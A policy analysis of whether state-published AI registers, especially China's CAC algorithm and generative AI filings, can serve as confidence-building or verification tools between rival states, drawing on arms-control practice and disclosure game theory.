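# Can published AI registers and filings help rival states verify each other?

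## What a state's AI registers could tell a rival

An AI register is a list of AI systems, services or developers that a public authority keeps and publishes in whole or in part. China's internet regulator has published one since August 2022. Britain has one for the algorithmic tools that government departments use, and the European Union's AI Act provides for a database of systems it classes as high-risk. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also lists registers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, which announced its first federal register in November 2025.

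A register is usually based on filings, the information that companies or agencies must give the authority. The public may see very little of this information. For example, a Chinese company that registers an algorithm files a security self-assessment, its monthly user numbers and the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm. But the published entry lists only a few items, such as the company's name, the product, its category and purpose, and a registration number.

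Foreign governments can also read a state's published AI registers. States that distrust each other have exchanged facts about their armed forces for decades, partly so that neither mistakes an exercise for an invasion. Published AI rules might serve some of the same purposes. Chinese and Western scientists proposed something similar in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which asked states to adopt model registration and disclosure, with verification methods to follow over time.

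Civilian AI registers leave out military systems. In China, companies must register services that reach the public, such as chatbots and recommendation feeds. A targeting model that the armed forces train for their own use has no public users, so it does not appear in the register. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

The omission matters because rivals mostly fear each other's armed forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that policymakers judge an adversary by its capabilities and intentions, and that a shift of military strength into software could make capabilities harder to compare. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, for example, but not what software can do. Such incomplete information may make miscalculation more likely, though the paper also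 allows that AI-assisted intelligence work could make military power easier to see.

Civilian registers still have some bearing on military AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which CNAS likens to the internal combustion engine, and a company that registers a chatbot may also supply an army. A rival can learn from the register that the company exists, roughly what it builds and which regulator it answers to, but not that it has an army contract. Extending the registers to weapons could help fill this gap, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed regulation of AI-enabled devices in such sensitive areas would face severe political obstacles.

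### Reading a state from outside

The rival wants legibility, which here means how far an outsider can work out, from what a state publishes, what its AI rules are, who applies them and to what. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the reverse case, a state trying to read its own population. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he describes a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for the residents. But several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own, and an ambulance dispatcher can't tell which one a caller means, so the state numbers the road Route 77. In Scott's account, surnames, land registers and censuses do the same for people and property, letting an official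 from elsewhere identify someone without asking the neighbours.

A foreign analyst is a stranger too, and gets some benefit from formats that a state designed for its own officials, because fixed categories and registration numbers are easier to work with than company brochures. But a rival has to take the categories it finds, whereas Scott's state could impose the ones it needed, often against stiff resistance.

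The rival is also easier to mislead. Scott observes that an outsider who cannot read a community depends on a "local tracker", who can manipulate him. Someone reading a register from abroad depends in the same way on the state they suspect. Measuring something can also change it. When France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them. Chinese AI developers can have the opposite incentive, to register more. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, so an analyst who counts entries to gauge the city's AI industry may partly be measuring the effect of the subsidy.

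A state's position on AI can be unclear because the state has not settled it or because the state is being vague on purpose, and a rival may not be able to tell which. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 US–China dialogue on AI, describes both governments as lacking the bureaucratic structures to develop agreements or carry them out. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which examines South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that states may be deliberately ambiguous to preserve their flexibility and keep access to more than one technological ecosystem.

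### Declaring, monitoring and verifying

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually short of a treaty limit, by which states make their conduct more predictable to each other. The idea is old, but the term entered diplomatic language with the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, concluded at the end of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under its measures, states would give prior notice of major military manoeuvres and invite each other's observers to watch. An American government text in the Ford Library calls the measures "modest but significant" and records that the smaller European countries had pushed for them.

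The Helsinki confidence-building measures were voluntary. Provisions for verifying such measures came only with the Stockholm Document of 1986, according to Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. A disclosure, such as a government's AI register, can therefore count as a confidence-building measure even if nobody has the means to check it.

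It is less clear whether a register counts as a confidence-building measure at all. Puscas allows that states can take such measures unilaterally, so publishing a register might qualify. There is also a precedent for disclosing rules rather than weapons, since states declare their legislation and regulations on a form under the Biological Weapons Convention. But Puscas also holds that states must jointly develop and apply the procedures behind a measure for it to produce trust, and no rival helped design China's register or the EU's.

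The form under the biological weapons treaty is a declaration, a statement of fact that one state gives another in an agreed format. States that regularly give each other declarations are conducting a data exchange. Verification is the separate task of judging, from evidence the declaring state does not control, whether a declaration is true or a commitment is kept.

Suppose state A declares to state B that it keeps twelve mobile missile launchers at a certain base. B then monitors the base by collecting data: its satellites pass over every few days, and its analysts count nine launchers in the open beside a closed shed with room for several more. Verification is the last step, in which B's government has to decide two things that no photograph can settle: whether nine launchers and a shed are consistent with twelve, and whether it would matter if the true number were fourteen.

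The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a background report for members of the US Congress, makes the same distinction. It treats the final evaluation as essentially political, because the data will almost always leave some uncertainty and leaders must decide what risk they can accept. The United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That standard doesn't require certainty, but it does require a definition of a significant violation, which nobody has worked out for most of what appears in AI registers.

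Checking an AI register involves similarly distinct steps. If A publishes an entry for a chatbot, B's analysts can download the app and confirm that it exists and that the named company runs it. From this monitoring, they can reasonably conclude that the entry is accurate on those points. But B probably cares about whether A's regulator tested the model before approving it, and for that it still has only A's word.

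### Who each record was made for

China's filing system, known as *beian* (roughly "putting on record"), serves the Chinese regulator. A company that fails to complete the filing may be unable to launch its service. By November 2025 the public list had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. The Cyberspace Administration of China releases the list in batches as Word documents, with no search page. Pi and colleagues conclude that the design puts regulatory oversight ahead of public transparency. A patient foreign reader can still learn something from the list. For example, the AI company DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

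The EU database is meant for a wider domestic audience, including regulators and the people whom high-risk AI systems affect. Companies that sell such systems, for example software that screens job applicants, are to register them in the database, which the European Commission runs. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. A foreign government would be reading public entries meant for people such as European job applicants. It would also have to allow for a delay, since the EU in 2026 postponed the act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports.

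Arms-control data exchanges, by contrast, are meant for rivals to read. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement first adopted in 1990, states agreed to give each other yearly figures on their troops and major weapons. Nuclear treaties went further. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months of New START, their nuclear treaty that took effect in February 2011. In the same period, the Americans carried out 16 inspections in Russia and the Russians carried out 17 in the United States. Officials who prepared those figures knew that the other side would compare them with satellite images and might send inspectors.

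A filing made for a domestic regulator may sometimes be better evidence than a record made for a rival. A state that writes for its adversary has every reason to think about what the adversary will believe. A Chinese start-up filling in a form for its own regulator is presumably thinking about getting its product approved, and it risks fines or removal from app stores if it does not comply. Its entry may therefore be more candid than anything a foreign ministry would draft. But the form has no field for the things a rival would ask about, and the state still chooses which parts of the filing to publish.

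### Whether it is true, and whether anything is missing

Anyone who reads a rival's disclosure needs to know whether what the state has declared is true (correctness) and whether it has left out anything it should have declared (completeness). Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of this distinction in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, made twice-yearly visits to the facilities that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Those areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thome (1992), a former senior member of the agency's safeguards staff. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities in 1991 showed that inspections focused on declared facilities could miss activities elsewhere. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and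 the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts that the agency's governing bodies then reaffirmed that inspections should also establish the absence of undeclared material and activities.

Completeness is much harder to test than correctness. An inspector can test correctness by picking an item from the list and going to see it, but to test completeness, they need some idea of what a full list would contain, and they have to get it from another source. The IAEA has held that this problem cannot be effectively addressed without a high level of co-operation from the state concerned, which rivals can't count on.

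AI registers are hard to check for both correctness and completeness. Even the home authorities may be unsure whether entries are correct. Pi and colleagues doubt how far Chinese regulators can fully verify the detailed submissions they receive, and nobody formally reviews entries in the British system. Completeness depends on what a state is required to declare. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) calls nuclear material undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it, and that duty comes from an agreement that inspectors can read. China has no agreement with a rival about what its AI register must contain. It could therefore leave out a military model without breaking any rule, and the register may be complete under Chinese law even though a rival could not learn of the model from it.

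## Deciding what a disclosure has to show

A government that reads a rival's AI register in search of "confidence" will not know when it has found it. Its analysts need particular claims that evidence could support or undermine. Suppose state A publishes its AI rules and a rival, B, reads them. B would want to establish five claims, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. A rule exists. For example, A's law requires developers to test a chatbot before they offer it to the public.
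2. A named body can enforce the rule. A's regulator has the legal power to demand the test results and block a launch.
3. That body does enforce it. The regulator has refused or withdrawn chatbots whose developers skipped the tests.
4. A given system has a stated property. One named model will not help its users attack a power grid, say.
5. Nothing relevant is undeclared. A has no other model of the kind that worries B, whether in a company, a ministry or the armed forces.

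The text of a law mostly shows that a rule exists and who can enforce it, although a regulator with wide legal powers may lack the staff to use them. Enforcement is harder to see from abroad, but it can leave evidence that the regulator does not control, such as a company's complaint about a refusal or an app's disappearance from the stores.

No legal text can show what a model will do. Arms inspectors under the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model operates from its internal structure, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A model can also change after a test.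 *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that made it refuse certain requests.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared large-scale computing into accounting for everything that known data centres do and ruling out hidden ones. It also warns that a state can verify compliance with a technical rule and still not know whether the rule addresses the danger. For example, even if B confirmed that a model scored below the permitted level on a test of weapons knowledge, B would need a separate argument that the test measures the risk it cares about.

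### When an interested party's word is worth something

A wants B to believe all five claims whether or not they are true. How much B can learn from A's statements depends largely on what A would lose by lying or keeping quiet.

A statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the fact lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

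An invented case shows how coarse the ranges can get. Suppose the strictness of A's safety testing is a number between 0 and 1, and B considers every value equally likely. A always wants B to act as if the number were 0.1 higher than it is, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between how B acts and how that side wants B to act. A can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A would be tempted to exaggerate with finer messages, so B would not believe them. If A wanted to inflate the number by 0.25 or more, B could learn nothing from its messages.

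When two parties' interests are wholly opposed, talk is no more informative than babbling, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*. Rival states' interests are not usually that opposed. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, even argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But the cheap-talk model assumes that the receiver knows how far the sender's preferences differ from its own, and rivals are often unsure what the other side wants. A state can probably give more weight to a rival's statements about dangers they share, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, than to statements about the rival's military strength.

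If B can check a statement afterwards, even A's silence may be informative. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. The buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because if he had seven he would say so and charge more. A seller who says nothing presumably has an empty box. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises a similar argument that Paul Milgrom made in 1981. The firm with the best news discloses it, and silence then implies less than the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on down, in a process economists call unravelling.

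If A publishes the names of the models that passed a safety test, B would often be wrong to conclude, by this reasoning, that every other model failed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that unravelling is complete only if disclosure is free and the audience knows that the sender has the information. But publishing test results may help a rival's engineers, and A's government may say nothing about a private company's model simply because it has never tested it.

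A also can't easily prove that it has held nothing back. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before it seeks outside investors. The manager then shows them accurate returns but chooses the starting date, and can leave out a bad first year. However long the record is, investors can't rule out an earlier, worse period. B has the same problem with a list of approved models.

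*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that full disclosure depends on a receiver who responds to every small improvement in the news. When B is deciding whether to sign an agreement, it has only two options, so A may gain nothing by revealing a slightly better safety record.

Misreading silence can do great harm. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign that it had something to hide. After the 2003 invasion it emerged that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a refusal to co-operate can count as a sign of violation. That is more reasonable when the state has agreed beforehand to answer, and A has made no such agreement with B about its AI register.

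A could also try to convince B by sending a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. Either signal works only if a state that didn't mean it would be unwilling to send it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, though he concedes that real leaders sometimes do.

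With AI, requiring a sacrifice as proof of restraint may discourage the restrained state rather than the aggressive one. Patell and Guest consider a United States that is close to overwhelming superiority through AI and wants to assure other states that it will not use that superiority against them. An aggressive government would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, because it could wait in safety and then strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a restrained government and 15 to an aggressive one. Both would give up 8 to be believed, only the aggressive one would give up 12, and neither would give up 20, so no size of sacrifice would single out the restrained government. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and a later government may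 not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

Publishing a register costs far less than mobilising an army, and it costs an honest state about as much as a dishonest one. It might constrain a government slightly, since domestic companies and citizens also rely on the entries and could object to false ones.

### What a filing adds, in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little a filing may be worth. The figures below are purely illustrative. B starts out thinking it 50% likely that A complies with its own testing rule. A then publishes a filing that describes the tests. B reckons that a complying state would publish such a filing with probability 0.95 and a violating state with probability 0.90, because the paperwork is easy. B's new belief that A complies is

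(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 51%.

Now suppose B instead runs its own check, which a complying state would pass with probability 0.95 and a violating state with probability 0.30. If A passes, B's belief that A is complying rises to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.15) = 76%. If A fails, it drops to about 7%. Complying states produce the favourable result equally often in both cases, but the check is better evidence because violating states seldom produce that result.

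More filings would not help B much. Ten would raise its belief to 63% if each were independent evidence, but a ministry willing to falsify one can falsify all ten. Outside checks can have the same problem if one trick defeats them all. B's starting belief still matters too. If it had begun at 20%, a passed check would have raised it only to 44%.

B can learn more from a missing filing than from a published one. On the original figures, B's belief that A is complying would fall from 50% to 33% if A published nothing. But that assumes complying states nearly always publish. If secrecy kept some of them from publishing, so that complying states published with probability 0.60 and violating states with probability 0.55, B's belief would fall only to 47%.

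### How much openness a state can afford

A could invite B to carry out the more informative outside checks, but states often refuse such inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain why. An arms-control deal needs enough transparency for the monitoring state to detect cheating, or the other side will be tempted to cheat. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own state in a war. Beyond some level of transparency, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if transparency revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

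Iraq's refusals fit this account. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could count ships under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though they do not claim that the trade-off explains all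 of that arming.

They expect the trade-off to be worse for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, because these need more intrusive inspection. By that reasoning, AI should be among the hardest cases. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military applications, as Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception*, but a language model can move from one to the other without being rebuilt. The trade-off is also worse where what inspectors need to see is kept alongside other secrets, as it would be in a data centre that serves both an army and a bank.

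Published rules are a much easier case. A must show its AI law to its own companies, so B learns little of military value by reading it or finding out which regulator applies it. The drawback for B is that states readily publish what is harmless or flattering. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without a deal. They also caution that voluntary reports may let a rival infer more than the state meant to disclose. For instance, a register of several thousand companies could help B decide which ones to sanction.

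Enforcement records are somewhat more sensitive, because they could show that A's regulator has few engineers and rarely refuses anyone. That would probably be more embarrassing than dangerous. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders similarly concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The trade-off is most severe for technical details, which B would need to confirm what a model can do or that no other model exists. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that current approaches to mutual verification would require extensive transparency, which could compromise national security and pass technology to competitors. Commercial secrets can be enough to stop a deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons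 Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. A can therefore disclose its rules and its regulator's powers at the least risk, but those are the claims B needs the least help checking.

### Five criteria for a useful disclosure

A disclosure is useful between rivals to the extent that it is checkable, complete, hard to fake, timely and tolerable to the discloser.

State A's disclosure is checkable if state B can compare it with evidence that A does not control, so its wording must be specific. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no definite meaning. An AI filing that says a model was "rigorously tested" has the same problem, but B could investigate a filing that gives the name of the test, the score and the model version.

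A disclosure is complete in scope if it covers everything B needs to know about, or at least states what it leaves out. If A says that its list excludes military models, B knows to look for them elsewhere. Otherwise, B can't tell whether a model missing from the list was outside its scope or should have been on it.

How costly a disclosure is to fake depends on who might fake it. A fine that would deter a start-up would do little to deter a government, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. In the Bayesian example, the cost of faking lowers a violating state's chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.30.

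A timely disclosure carries a date and reaches B before the facts have changed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models people who hold accurate observations of different ages. When certification costs money, those with fresh observations pay for it and those with stale ones stay silent. B might therefore treat an undated test result as an old one, especially if the developer has updated the model since the test.

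Finally, A must be able to tolerate the disclosure, or it will refuse to make it or stop making it. The INF negotiators met this condition at a missile factory that also made permitted missiles. The Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

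## Reading China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China first required filings for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a user sees next. The rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021), which took effect on 1 March 2022. Under Article 24, within ten working days of starting its service, a provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

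Article 24 sets the filing deadline after launch, so the filing was apparently meant as a record rather than a permit. Companies also propose their own public descriptions, so a foreign analyst reading the list mostly sees what companies chose to write about themselves.

Both duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Wang and Yang, in *AI Compliance in Practice (Part 1)*, trace the phrase to a separate Chinese rule on security assessments. The phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could move people to a particular activity. Wang and Yang advise companies to read it broadly, because almost any service that provides information to the public may count.

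This trigger depends on a service's audience, not on what its algorithm can do. A provider would probably have to file a horoscope chatbot with a few thousand users, but probably not a model that designs proteins for the staff of one laboratory, even though a rival state would have much more reason to ask about the protein model.

Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended the duties to software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Both the company that offers such a service and the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology must file, according to *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). Baidu has filed its ERNIE model in both roles, once for its consumer app and website and once for products it sells to businesses, so an analyst counting entries would count ERNIE twice.

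China's Interim Measures for generative AI services followed in August 2023. They require chatbots' output to represent "core socialist values", but on paper they changed very little about filing. Article 17 keeps the same trigger and refers companies to the 2022 procedure.

### Two filings for one chatbot

In practice, officials set up a second and much tougher filing beside the first. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructs it from Chinese documents and from interviews, between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. (Bit Wise is the pen name of a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.) For a public chatbot, the process goes roughly like this:

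1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing online. This step is largely a formality, and for many products nothing follows it.
2. The company sends the cyberspace office of its province a set of documents about the model, including the results of its own tests.
3. It opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before the public can.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
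5. Once the officials are satisfied, the service receives a filing number and goes on a public list, separate from the list of algorithms.

Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run the tests, while others said the offices only forward the documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* describes provincial offices passing applications to the national regulator but doesn't make clear who tests the model. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

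The CAC also hasn't published the questions testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that "content security", meaning control over what a model says, comes first. So a chatbot's entry on the list is probably better evidence that it avoids forbidden political topics than that it would refuse to help someone attack a power grid.

A third, lighter procedure covers products that run on someone else's filed model. For instance, a travel company that builds a public chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen would register with its local cyberspace office instead of filing nationally. In official usage, "filed" services have gone through the national procedure and "registered" applications through the local one.

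Some of these details may be out of date. The procedure changed so often in 2024 that one company's experience was a poor guide to the next one's, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications. In August 2024, the agency's head promised to streamline the process and lower companies' costs. By February 2026, Beijing's city government was offering companies one-to-one guidance and had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

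### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

The two filings ask companies for different things, but the public entries for both are short.

| | What the company submits | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Company and product details; training datasets; use of biometric or identity data; security self-assessment; measures against risks | About a page of short descriptions |
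| Generative AI filing | Security self-assessment; service agreement; rules for labelling training data; list of blocked keywords; set of test questions; test accounts | Name of the service, company, filing number and, for phone services, the brand of phone |

The first row comes largely from the user manual for the algorithm filing system, which Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared with the first 30 public entries. The public text was so general that it said almost nothing. Weibo, a social media platform, described how it ranks its most popular searches with a formula that amounts to

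(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate.

An outsider could have guessed most of this. The manual, by contrast, had a section for the name and source of each training dataset. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* covers the same manual and notes that companies could leave that section blank, so even the regulator may not have received all of this information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to give the regulator direct access to their algorithms or code.

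The filing system has Chinese critics as well as foreign ones. In the Chinese law article *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Obligations of Algorithmic Recommendation Providers*, Liu (2025) argues that the system lacks a mechanism for disclosing information and leaves unclear what a filing should contain.

Apple's entry shows how little the generative AI list contains. On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced the filing of seven generative AI services that run on phones (Xinhua, *Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services Complete Filing*, 2026). One was Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of writing, image and assistant tools. *Seven On-Phone Large Models Pass Filing* (Li, 2026) gives the filer as Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) and notes that the entries name the brand of phone each service runs on. *Apple Intelligence Completes Filing* (Daily News Digest, 2026) gives the filing number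 as Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057.

A foreign analyst can use the company name to find business records. MacTech's *Apple forms new data processing center in Shanghai* (2025) relayed from such records that the firm had a registered capital of $35 million and would work on software and data processing. The filing number starts with the city and the name of the service (*zhineng* means "intelligence"), and the next eight digits look like a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when the application began, Apple waited 13 months, but this is only a guess about how the CAC builds its numbers.

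The analyst would need other sources to learn whose models Apple was using. Alibaba told Reuters that its Qwen model would be part of the service, and an unnamed source said Baidu would be involved too, according to The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator*. The public still doesn't know what questions officials tested the service with, how it answered or whether officials made Apple change anything.

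### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise quotes two specialists who disagree about how close filing is to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports lawyers' observation that many AI firms no longer need a licence before they launch and only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

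China has two filings, which explains much of this disagreement. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing, and Sheehan's fits the model filing that public chatbots go through afterwards. Bit Wise concludes that regulators clearly get access to generative AI products before launch and can keep them offline.

The text of the law is less clear. Liu reports that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and argues for treating it as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that does not itself grant or remove anyone's rights. Another Chinese law article, *The Current Situation and Future Directions of Generative AI Algorithm Filing*, proposes giving filing authorities defined duties to accept documents, review them and tell applicants what is missing.

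Apple's long wait is strong evidence for the licensing view. The company announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 and agreed to use Alibaba's model in China in February 2025. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* (2026) cites the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who reported that by March 2026 the Chinese version had been technically ready for months and was waiting for the regulator. On 31 March the service appeared on Chinese iPhones, apparently by mistake, and Apple withdrew it. A Shanghai lawyer, You Yunting, warned that this brief release could expose Apple to penalties. If the rule only required Apple to register within ten working days after launch, the company would have had little to fear. Once the service was on the list, the state newspaper China Daily described it as "approved" in the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China,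 Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

But the wait may have had little to do with safety. MacTech, citing the Financial Times, reports that a senior CAC official expected foreign companies to face a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local ones. A government that can block products can do so to help domestic industry as well as to keep out dangerous models. The phone maker OPPO, whose service was in the same batch, described its own filing as routine compliance (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Seven Phone Models Obtain Filing*, 2026).

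Whether filing is registration or licensing would matter to Washington if it and Beijing agreed to keep public chatbots from explaining how to make nerve agents. If filing is registration, an entry would show only that a company had submitted its paperwork, and China would need a new power to stop an offending chatbot from launching. If filing is licensing, the CAC could add questions about nerve agents to the tests it already runs, and each later entry would mean that officials had asked those questions and accepted the answers. Beijing would also find it hard to disown a chatbot that its officials had tested and approved.

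Even then, Washington would depend on the competence of the CAC's testers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting where employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The meeting took place before the agency began testing chatbots, so its staff may well have learned a lot since.

### The official totals

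The CAC publishes running totals for generative AI. Bit Wise gives the figure for August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the year's additions; subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. The early 2026 figures come from two notices that Digital Policy Alert summarises under the title *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The summary for March and April gives only new entries, so the April totals below add these to the previous totals. The June figures are from Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026), and the August figures are from Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026). The latest figures are from the Cyberspace Administration of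 China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

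These totals are separate from the older, longer list of algorithms. A chatbot can be on both lists, so adding their totals would count some products twice.

A foreign ministry that used the totals to count Chinese AI models would also get a number that is far too high. By the end of October 2026 there were 2,200 filed services and registered applications, but more than two-fifths of them were applications that run on a model someone else had filed. That share is growing. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications while the CAC accepted 133 filings.

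Each total in the 2026 notices equals the previous total plus the new entries, with nothing subtracted. Companies can cancel a filing under Article 17, and AI products often close, so the CAC is probably counting every service that has ever completed the procedure. If so, nobody can tell from the totals how many services are still running, or whether the CAC has ever withdrawn a filing. The agency's latest announcement does mention one existing filing whose details had changed.

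The notices have become more timely. When Bit Wise wrote, the CAC had updated its national list only in April and August 2024, though provincial offices posted new entries as they went along. In 2026 the CAC has issued figures every two months, usually ten to twenty days after the period ends. A rival state can therefore follow the totals fairly closely, but it can't tell how long a given product waited to be counted.

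### New categories and a law in preparation

The CAC has recently brought new kinds of product into the system, starting with seven phone services in July 2026. Three more phone services followed in September and October. Li notes that the July entries, unlike earlier announcements, named a phone brand. This small addition shows that the CAC can add a field to the public list.

Interim rules on services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, came into force in July 2026, and the CAC's announcement for September and October includes one service of this type. The same announcement repeats the requirement that generative AI products already on the market display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. An analyst in another country can therefore open a Chinese app, find the number and look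 it up on the list.

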